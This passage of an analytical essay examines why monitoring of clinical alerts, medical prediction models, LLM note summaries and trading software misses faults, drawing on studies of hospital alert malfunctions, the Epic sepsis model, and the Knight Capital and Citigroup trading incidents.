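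Feedback from clinicians is also biased towards extra alerts, because many systems invite a comment only when somebody overrides an alert. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in which software confused different forms of a drug, such as tablets and eye drops. Comments from annoyed users exposed three of the faults that produced extra alerts. One user wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!" in response to an alert that kept prompting clinicians to arrange blood monitoring for patients on the drug. Monitoring is necessary when cyclosporine is used to prevent organ rejection, but not when it treats dry eyes.

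Nobody can leave a comment on an alert that never appears. Another of the nine faults affected an alert that suggests treatment for smokers who are not already receiving any. In 2021 US regulators approved a nasal spray for dry eyes that contains varenicline, a drug long used in tablets to help people stop smoking. The software automatically counted the spray as a smoking treatment, so the alert did not fire for smokers who used it. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checking the hospital's drug lists.

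### How technical teams learn of faults

To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright, Hickman and colleagues emailed a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the senior doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. The officers could name several ways they had found malfunctions.

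| How officers had found malfunctions | Officers, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Reports from users | 24 (83%) |
| Their own use of the system | 14 (48%) |
| Ongoing testing | 9 (31%) |
| Reviewing reports on the alerts' performance | 6 (21%) |

None was totally confident that their hospital could prevent or catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

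These percentages are shares of officers, so they don't mean that users found 83% of malfunctions. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and officers who had dealt with malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. Like the public record of failures, the survey covers only malfunctions that somebody discovered, so it probably leaves out many missing alerts.

Later work partly corrects for this. Wright, Ai and colleagues classified 68 malfunctions from 14 sites across the United States. Interviews and surveys could reveal only faults that people already knew about, so the researchers also searched alert firing data from four organisations for sudden changes, and found several faults that nobody there had known about. Across all 68 malfunctions, user reports were still the most common way faults were found. Many faults produced extra alerts, but missing alerts were also common.

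Searching the data takes effort. In Oregon, Kassakian and colleagues found 21 suspicious patterns by looking at graphs. Four were malfunctions and eight had innocent explanations, such as a change in the patients a clinic saw. They could not explain the other nine, partly because some of the changes were years old and edits to a rule had overwritten the earlier version. They estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will have one or two malfunctions a year. If all nine unexplained patterns were malfunctions, their estimate would be nearly four a year.

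The researchers in the Boston investigation were surprised that users often knew about malfunctions while software developers and safety leaders mostly did not. They don't say which malfunctions users knew about, but they also found that users were less likely to report missing alerts than incorrect ones. A fault that clinicians know about can last as long as one that both they and the technical team miss, if clinicians assume somebody is already fixing it or have no easy way to report it. When a technical team receives no complaints, the alerts may be working, clinicians may be unable to see a fault, or they may have stopped reporting it.

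### When a trained model flags too few patients

Similar failures occur with machine learning. At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, a model estimates the risk that a patient with cancer will die within 180 days. If the estimate is above 10%, the system prompts the oncologist to talk to the patient about their wishes for treatment and the end of life. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines the model's output for 237,336 appointments in 2019 and 2020.

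The model classed 35.0% of appointments as high-risk before the pandemic but only 28.2% from June to December 2020, although the overall death rate was similar. Among patients who died within 180 days, the share it had flagged fell from 58.8% to 42.3%. A likely reason is that patients were having fewer blood tests. The share of appointments with no laboratory test in the preceding months rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and the average predicted risk was 1.5% for these appointments and 14.0% for the rest. Some patients without tests were healthier, but others had probably stayed away from the hospital.

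An oncologist could not easily notice this, because a missing prompt looked the same as a low predicted risk. The monitor's usual summary figures might not have shown it either. The published abstract of *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the journal version of the study, reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match actual death rates, and *discrimination* is how well the model ranks patients who die above those who survive. Both can stay fairly stable while prompts disappear, because a drop in a patient's score from 11% to 9% barely affects either measure but removes the prompt.

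*Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* (KFF Health News, 2025) reports that a routine technical check revealed the decline. The article describes the model as 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, but that number seems to be the drop in the share of appointments flagged. The share of deaths flagged in advance fell by more than twice as much. Neither the article nor the study mentions an oncologist noticing the decline. By the end of 2020 the scores had begun to recover, probably because patients were returning to routine care, so the fault might have faded without anyone finding it.

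Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to have the conversation with patients who needed it. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* reports an earlier randomised trial in which the prompts raised the rate of these conversations among high-risk patients from 3.6% to 15.2%. If losing a prompt reversed that gain, every 100 missed prompts would mean about 12 fewer conversations. That estimate is probably too high, because the oncologists in the trial also received performance reports and comparisons with their peers, and a missing prompt would not undo the effect of those.

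Counting flags could have revealed the problem at Pennsylvania, but it would not work for a model at the US Veterans Health Administration that predicts whether a veteran will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied the model's scores for more than five million veterans a year in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. The model ranks veterans against each other, and several offices treat the top 10% as high-risk, so the number of flags stays the same however badly the model performs. When it wrongly leaves out one veteran, another is flagged instead.

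Between 2019 and 2020, the share of hospitalisations and deaths that the model flagged in advance fell from 50.2% to 48.0%, a difference of about 3,534 veterans. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 0.3, so the fall may be due to chance. Kolla and colleagues also estimate that false positives rose by 18,288 from 2016 to 2020. Much of that increase follows from the fixed size of the list. Hospitalisations and deaths became less common, so a larger share of the top 10% were bound to be false positives.

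A language model can produce an output that silently omits information. KFF Health News describes a Stanford team that compared language models' summaries of patients' medical histories with what a physician would write. Even in the best case, the models had an error rate of 35%, though newer models may do better. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, gave the example of a summary that leaves out the word "fever". A monitor who counts summaries would find one for every patient, as expected. The doctor would see a fluent summary with no visible gap, and would have to read the full record to discover what was missing.

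## Records that mislead the monitor

The monitor has something to examine only when an alert fires. The record then shows what the clinician did next, and a monitor who never sees the patients has to judge the alert largely from that record. But a clinician's response depends on much more than whether the alert was correct. The response can also change what happens to the patient, which changes the outcome the monitor later uses to score the alert.

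### What an override leaves out

In the first half of 2023, the Mayo Clinic's record system had about 1,500 different *interruptive* alerts, which appear on screen in the middle of a clinician's work. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides in Mayo's hospitals, as Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues found in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025).

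For eight of the eleven, the override rate was steady and averaged 95.0%. On a dashboard they would look like eight bad alerts. A panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff reviewed them and found several different problems:

- One alert, with a 99% override rate, warned doctors that nobody had verified a new patient's home medications. It often fired because a doctor had opened the list before the pharmacist finished checking it. The warning was accurate but premature.
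- An alert about suicidal thoughts, at 98%, responded to diagnoses such as depression on the patient's problem list, even if the patient had come to hospital for something else. It also gave the nurse no action to take.
- Four alerts existed to meet regulatory or compliance requirements. One of these, at 96%, asked nurses for blood transfusion records that they could not complete during that encounter.

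A monitor who saw only the override rates might switch off all eight alerts. But the medication alert needs better timing, the suicide alert needs a different trigger, and the hospital may not be free to remove the compliance alerts.

The other three alerts had risen sharply during the study. Their override rate averaged 95.3%, so the rate alone would not have distinguished them from the steady ones. One was the infection-isolation alert, which warns that a patient is not under the right isolation precautions. It jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, and grew to almost 10% of overrides.

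The expert panel was not familiar with this alert, so the researchers assembled two groups to investigate it. The technical group included an IT specialist, a records analyst and an informatics nurse. They reviewed the alert's triggers, its firings and the types of user who received it. They found no error in its logic and no change to the alert during the study.

Interviews with the second group, mainly clinical staff and managers from the affected site, gave a fuller explanation. Around the time of the jump, the Mayo Clinic had stopped requiring masks everywhere except around high-risk patients, such as those with weakened immune systems. The alert had also changed. Its designers had meant it to give infection control administrators a list of patients to follow up, but it was later altered to interrupt nurses and doctors. Bedside nurses at the site considered this kind of surveillance outside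 their role. Many were new because staff turnover was high, and the site had more complex patients and infection protocols than the rest of the organisation.

Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently, and only to infection control administrators. They did not estimate how much each factor contributed, but the technical group found that the alert had not changed since January, so nurses were probably receiving it well before the jump. The new masking policy is therefore the most likely trigger.

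The study does not report how many of the dismissed alerts were correct. A nurse who dismisses an alert as somebody else's job has not judged whether the patient is in the right isolation, so some overrides may have hidden real mismatches that nobody dealt with. A menu of override reasons would have shown that nurses were dismissing alerts for this reason only if "not my job" had been one of the options.

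### Acceptance is weak evidence too

Neither an override nor an acceptance proves whether an alert was right. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) studied prescription alerts in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. These alerts appear as text beside an order and require no response. The log counted an alert as accepted if the doctor withdrew or changed the order.

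A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patients' records for 382 alerts, of which the log classed 200 as overridden and 182 as accepted. Many doctors who had apparently accepted an alert ordered the same drug again for the same patient within 48 hours. With those cases counted as overrides, the override rate was 92.9%. An earlier study by the same group, which relied on the log alone, reported 61.9%.

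Some of that gap has other causes. The later study deliberately chose alerts that doctors often override, and the hospital had changed its alert database. But within the 382 cases alone, the reviewers counted 355 overrides, so at least 155 of the 182 "accepted" alerts were overrides in practice. These repeat orders could be found in the patient's record, but a doctor who corrects an AI output by phoning a colleague may leave no trace.

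If the monitor used the log to label accepted alerts as correct and overridden ones as false alarms, many of the labels would be wrong. The reviewers judged only 14 of the 182 accepted alerts and 14 of the 200 overridden ones clinically appropriate. By their judgment, 168 accepted alerts and 14 overridden ones would be mislabeled, or 48% of all alerts. The exact figure is uncertain because the reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were appropriate. Still, accepted alerts were about as likely to be appropriate as overridden ones, so a model retrained on these labels would mostly learn to predict which alerts doctors override.

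Using a diagnosis as the label does not always solve the problem, because clinicians' actions can be part of the diagnosis. One example is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) identified cases automatically from hospital records. A patient counted as having sepsis if there were signs of organ dysfunction around the time that clinicians suspected an infection. Clinicians were taken to suspect an infection if the records showed an order for a culture of blood or another body fluid, together with at least two doses of antibiotics.

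Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing because of dehydration, and the model wrongly warns of sepsis. A cautious doctor orders a culture and starts antibiotics. The patient now meets the definition of sepsis, so the false alarm counts as a correct prediction. If the model instead misses a real case and no doctor treats it, the patient never meets the definition, and the miss counts as a correct negative. Both errors make the model look better than it is, and both occur when the doctor and the model agree.

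The same problem affects hospitals that use one language model to check another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts a patient's visit note but leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. An AI judge may pass the note. The paper cites a test of eight judge designs, which detected added or altered facts well but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. If a doctor also signs the note without noticing the gap, the monitor has two approvals and no sign of an error.

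Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians review a random sample of cases that nobody flagged, including cases where the judge and the clinician agreed. These reviewers should not see the judge's verdict, which could sway them. In a mammography study cited in the paper, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. The main drawback is the time that clinicians would spend on these reviews. If one approved note in 100 has a serious omission, they would have to read about 300 notes for a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one such note.

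### When treatment makes a good alert look false

Even an accurate record of what happened to the patient can mislead, because clinicians use many medical predictions to prevent the event predicted. In a worked example, a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate, and the model flags 100 of 1,000. With ordinary care, 60 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, as would 40 of the other 900.

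Doctors give an extra treatment to 80 of the flagged patients, including 48 of the 60 who would otherwise deteriorate. The treatment works in three quarters of those 48, so it prevents 36 deteriorations.

| | With ordinary care | After doctors act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
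| Share of alerts that appear correct | 60% | 24% |
| Share of deteriorations that the model flagged | 60% | 37.5% |

The model is as good as before, but 36 of its 60 correct alerts now look like false alarms. If doctors treated every flagged patient and the treatment always worked, all 60 would look like false alarms.

Doctors cannot correct this impression from individual cases, because a patient who stays well after treatment may have been saved by it or may never have been in danger. They may come to think that the model overestimates risk, while the monitor sees that the share of correct alerts has fallen from 60% in testing to 24%. If the doctors and the monitor discuss this, each will seem to confirm the other's view, and they may agree to switch off a model that prevents 36 deteriorations in every 1,000 patients.

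*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success* (Lenert and colleagues, 2019) describes this effect in general terms. The more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model appears to degrade. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) estimates the size of the effect in simulations. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of alerts that were correct was about 65% below its true value, and measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value.

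A monitor who knows about this effect could make the opposite mistake and dismiss real decay as a sign of success. Suppose the model has decayed until only 24 of its 100 flagged patients would deteriorate, and doctors ignore its alerts. The share of correct alerts would again be 24%, but more of the patients who deteriorate would be unflagged. If 100 patients deteriorate in total, the model now misses 76 of them, compared with 40 before. Ansari and colleagues show that treatment does not distort results for unflagged patients as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. This makes missed cases a useful check, although they could also increase because patients have become sicker.

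Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers a machine that oxygenates blood only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model gives one group of transplant patients a 9% chance, so they are denied the machine and die. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, it predicts a 0% chance. Doctors see the deaths they expected and the monitor sees accurate predictions, even if some of the patients could have survived with the machine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) adds that if a model ranks patients less well after deployment, this may be a sign that it is helping them.

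### Remedies and what they cost

Retraining a model after its accuracy falls can make matters worse. In the worked example, a retrained model would estimate a 24% risk for patients like the 100 originally flagged. It might then stop flagging them, and doctors would stop giving the treatment that had lowered their risk. HealthDay, a medical news service, describes a simulation of this problem in intensive care. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model for predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) after one retraining.

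Lenert and colleagues recommend modelling the treatment and the outcome together. Just adding treatment to the model's inputs is risky because sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may associate treatment with danger and raise its risk estimate for patients whom the treatment has protected. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment. These models need detailed data, ideally from randomised trials, or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

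Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, instead monitor only patients who did not receive the extra treatment, since it could not have altered their outcomes. Most of these patients have low predicted risks, so the model's overall accuracy among them would be misleading. The method therefore checks calibration at each level of predicted risk. It adds up the differences between predictions and outcomes and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

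This works if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared untreated. The worked example meets this condition, because 12 of the 20 untreated flagged patients deteriorate, matching the true rate of 60%. In practice, doctors may leave a flagged patient untreated because the patient looks well, so perhaps only six of the 20 would deteriorate. The second condition is that any such bias stays constant. The monitor could then use 30% as its baseline, and a fall to 15% would mean that the true rate had also fallen by 15 percentage points.

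Doctors could break the second condition by responding sensibly to a fault in the model. If the model gets worse and doctors suspect it, they may begin to rely more on signs that the software does not record. This changes the kind of patient they leave untreated, which can hide the model's decline from the monitor. When Feng and colleagues simulated a shift of this kind at the same moment as the decline, the method's power to detect the decline fell by 30%, though they consider that timing unlikely.

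Too much trust in the model can cause a different problem by delaying the alarm. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the change mainly affected high-risk patients, the alarm came much later, because few of them remained untreated. When the change also affected low-risk patients, trust made little difference to when the alarm came. Retraining also delayed alarms, by a median of 80 patients after a large change, but after smaller changes it often repaired the model before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

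Hospitals could avoid these assumptions by hiding the model's predictions for a random group of patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this becomes harder to justify once the model is part of normal care. In the worked example, hiding predictions for a tenth of patients would give the monitor clean evidence on about ten patients whom the model would have flagged, but it would also allow three to four deteriorations that treatment would have prevented. Randomising whole wards or hospitals is another option, but Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

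Monitors could instead track whether patients' outcomes improve. But outcomes may fail to improve because doctors ignore the alerts or because no good treatment exists, and any improvement may be seasonal. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests using earlier outcomes to speed up monitoring, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival, but treatment can change those outcomes too.

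Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events the treatment prevented and adding them back. In the worked example, the alerts led doctors to treat 80 more patients, which lowered those patients' average risk by 45 percentage points and prevented 36 deteriorations. Adding these to the 24 that occurred gives the true figure of 60. In simulations, the corrected measures closely followed the true ones.

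The correction depends on knowing how well the treatment works. If the hospital underestimates the treatment's effect by a third, it adds back only 24 deteriorations and concludes that 48% of alerts are correct. If it overestimates the effect, it may not notice that the model has become worse. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient, so it can't be used for models that recalculate risk throughout a hospital stay.

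### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a US company that sells electronic record systems, released one such model for sepsis in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, and it has had several outside evaluations. The first version used antibiotics as an input, which could make its predictions look more useful than they were. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the patient's score could rise before the patient met the formal definition. The prediction would then count as early and correct, although the doctor already suspected it. Neither the doctor nor the monitor would have an error to report, because the alert, though too late to help, was correct.

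*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered. The researchers used records of 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis.

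| Predictions included | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

A monitor who included the whole stay in the evaluation would have judged the model strong, although it did no better than chance before clinicians acted. The choice between the last two rows matters because in 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the criteria were met.

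Early prediction is also harder because less information is available. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before treatment, but Epic's fell further. In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" of sepsis. Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients. The Michigan study covered only one medical centre. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations.

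These results describe the first version. Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that the second version's inputs still include the medications patients receive. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

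Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The second version's AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. It still produced many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

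The evaluation may also miss some of the new model's limitations. It excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable. The formal criteria can lag behind clinical judgement. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians who reviewed descriptions of real cases recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the criteria.

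Contaminated labels may also have favoured the second version in the comparison. Only its alerts reached clinicians during the study, while the first version ran silently. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient without sepsis, it could have helped create the label by which it was counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results, but point out that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. However, the earlier rates came from a period when the first version was sending alerts, so they may have been contaminated too. Running both versions silently would have been a fairer test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

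## Warnings that reach nobody who can act: trading firms

In many of the hospital cases, neither the clinicians nor the technical staff had a clear sign of the fault. Some trading firms, by contrast, have had many accurate warnings and still lost large sums. A warning can limit a loss only if it reaches someone who reads it, understands it and has the authority to act, or if it triggers an automatic stop.

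Trading firms split oversight much as hospitals do. Traders and business managers are responsible for what the firm buys and sells, while technology and risk staff watch the systems. One difference is that nobody approves each order when software sends hundreds or thousands a second, so the decision-maker often judges only the positions that build up. Knight Capital and Citigroup both divided oversight this way, although their software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the modern sense.

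### One server out of eight

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 a fault in SMARS cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructs the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

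The fault developed over nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was filled. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

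In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. "Yes" had meant "use Power Peg" and would now mean "use the new code". The firm installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers, where "yes" still meant "use Power Peg". Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

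When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

### What each group at Knight could see

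The first warnings came at 8:01, when SMARS was already processing some orders for early trading. By the time the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

Reading the emails might not have been enough, because understanding them required knowing that Power Peg was a function Knight had abandoned in 2003 and that the new release should have deleted it. Somebody who had worked on the release might have realised that old code was still running, but anyone else could have thought a message about a disabled, obsolete function was harmless. Nobody used the emails to diagnose the problem, even after the market opened.

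At the opening, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in an account that temporarily held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, so staff had to know it already. The screen gave no automatic alerts, and in heavy trading it lagged and showed wrong figures. The account also mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to trace the buildup.

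The account's limit was $2 million. If the unwanted positions had all gone into it at an even pace, they would have passed that limit in about one second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.

Another part of Knight's order-handling system had the information that Power Peg lacked. It had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but it did not pass this to SMARS. The SEC also found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check would have shown millions of orders going out for 212 coming in.

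The technology team knew that the router was malfunctioning and tried to find the cause while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", and those servers now treated the flag as an instruction to use Power Peg. If the flagged orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share that went wrong rose from one in eight to all.

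Going back to the previous version is a common response to a faulty release, but it failed here because the release had changed both the code and the meaning of the flag, and the team reversed only the code. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the bad orders even if no one understood them. But Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident, and the SEC concluded that technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

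### What the rule already required

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors or duplicates. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's 2013 press release describes the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

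Knight's compliance, business and technology staff had taken part in a review of its controls, and the firm concluded that they complied. But the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that the monitoring screen could not block an order. In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

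### Were the warnings obvious only afterwards?

John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, objects to concluding from the SEC's order that Knight ignored obvious warnings. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a 2013 post on the blog Kitchen Soap, he argues that a list of things Knight could have done does not explain why its staff did what they did. The SEC's task was to decide whether the firm had broken rules. Its order does not explain why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code, or why the team thought that removing that code would help. Allspaw also asks whether people would judge Knight's precautions as harshly if it had lost only $1,000.

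This objection is convincing for the emails. Allspaw points out that people looking back at any outage can find warning signs that were missed. Whether 97 emails should have stood out depends on how many similar ones staff received on an ordinary morning, which the SEC does not give. The objection also makes the decision to remove the new code look more reasonable than its result suggests.

The argument is weaker for the missing limits. In a comment on the post, a reader called JC says that the SEC had required limits of this kind before the accident. Allspaw replies that the rule asks only for "appropriate" thresholds, which firms would interpret differently. But Knight had already chosen a $2 million limit for the account and had not linked it to its orders. It also had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups. A reviewer could have criticised this on 31 July,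 the day before the accident.

Better investigations would help only up to a point. Richard Cook, a safety researcher, writes in a comment on the same post that people warned about hindsight bias still show it in experiments.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, each describe what happened next in a *Final Notice* (2024).

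The trader checked the order using a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. That morning the price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. This figure misled the trader, who was expecting to see 58 million and did not look at the other fields, several of which showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and these removed $248 billion of orders. The rest were *soft blocks*, which the trader could dismiss all at once without reading. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million in total, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, showed the total value as "cannot be found".

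After the trader dismissed the soft blocks, a final confirmation box appeared. This one did show the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. So at least one accurate warning reached someone who had the authority to cancel the order and knew enough to see that the figure was absurd.

Habit may be part of the explanation. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that the warning pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months before that incident, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft blocks in this system were appropriate. If traders were routinely dismissing the warnings, the people responsible for the controls had no figures showing it.

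| Time on 2 May 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The team that monitors orders from Citigroup's own traders hands over to another desk because of scheduled leave |
| 08:56 | The trader dismisses the warnings and confirms the order |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | The covering desk's monitoring screen receives 284 alerts about large orders |
| 09:07 | The trader notices the wrong position in a risk system |
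| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk |
| About four hours later | The second team follows up, having had no reply |

The covering desk normally monitored orders from outside clients. Each of its 284 alerts concerned an order worth more than $25 million, and the screen showed that they all came from one trading desk and one trader. Nobody escalated them. As share prices fell, the covering desk answered questions from clients, phoned other trading desks and checked newswires to find out what was moving the market, even though the orders responsible were on its own monitoring screen.

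The second monitoring team looked for signs of disorderly markets across the whole firm. Citigroup's trading system had started suspending some of the orders, but this team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have shown. The team sent its email to the desk that had already failed to act on the other alerts.

The trader found the mistake while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk system showed a growing position of $800 million that would gain if prices fell, when it should have shown one of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose. Unlike the senior staff at Knight, the trader knew what the number should have been and could trace the error to a particular order and cancel that order.

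By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Automatic controls prevented a far larger loss. Hard blocks and other checks stopped $255 billion of the basket before trading began, and the trading system later suspended orders worth another $163 billion. The algorithm was also spreading its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA says such a block would have stopped the entire order.

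The FCA fined the subsidiary £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised on the case.

### Other gaps between Citigroup's traders and monitors

The Prudential Regulation Authority describes three earlier incidents at the same firm in which only one side, or neither, had the relevant information.

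In May 2018 a client wanted to move a large holding of shares to Citigroup, which required matching buy and sell orders. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The trader had not told the monitoring desk that the orders belonged together, and the desk's software did not link them. Staff resubmitted part of the buy order but did not see the rejected sell order until after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

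In the November 2020 incident, a software update intended for clients' orders also applied price limits to the firm's own trades. The technical side knew about the change, but nobody had told the trading desk. A trader noticed only because the trades were taking so long.

In May 2021 neither side had a warning. Four months earlier, Citigroup's technical staff had switched off a check that duplicated another one. Because of a software bug, this also disabled several other controls, including one against duplicate orders. When an order went wrong, the router sent about 600 orders a second to an exchange, more than a million in all. The risk staff received no notifications because the control that would have generated them was disabled. The exchange noticed the problem and told Citigroup. This was a silent omission like those in the hospital cases, except that the missing alert was meant for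 the monitor.

### Two Sigma

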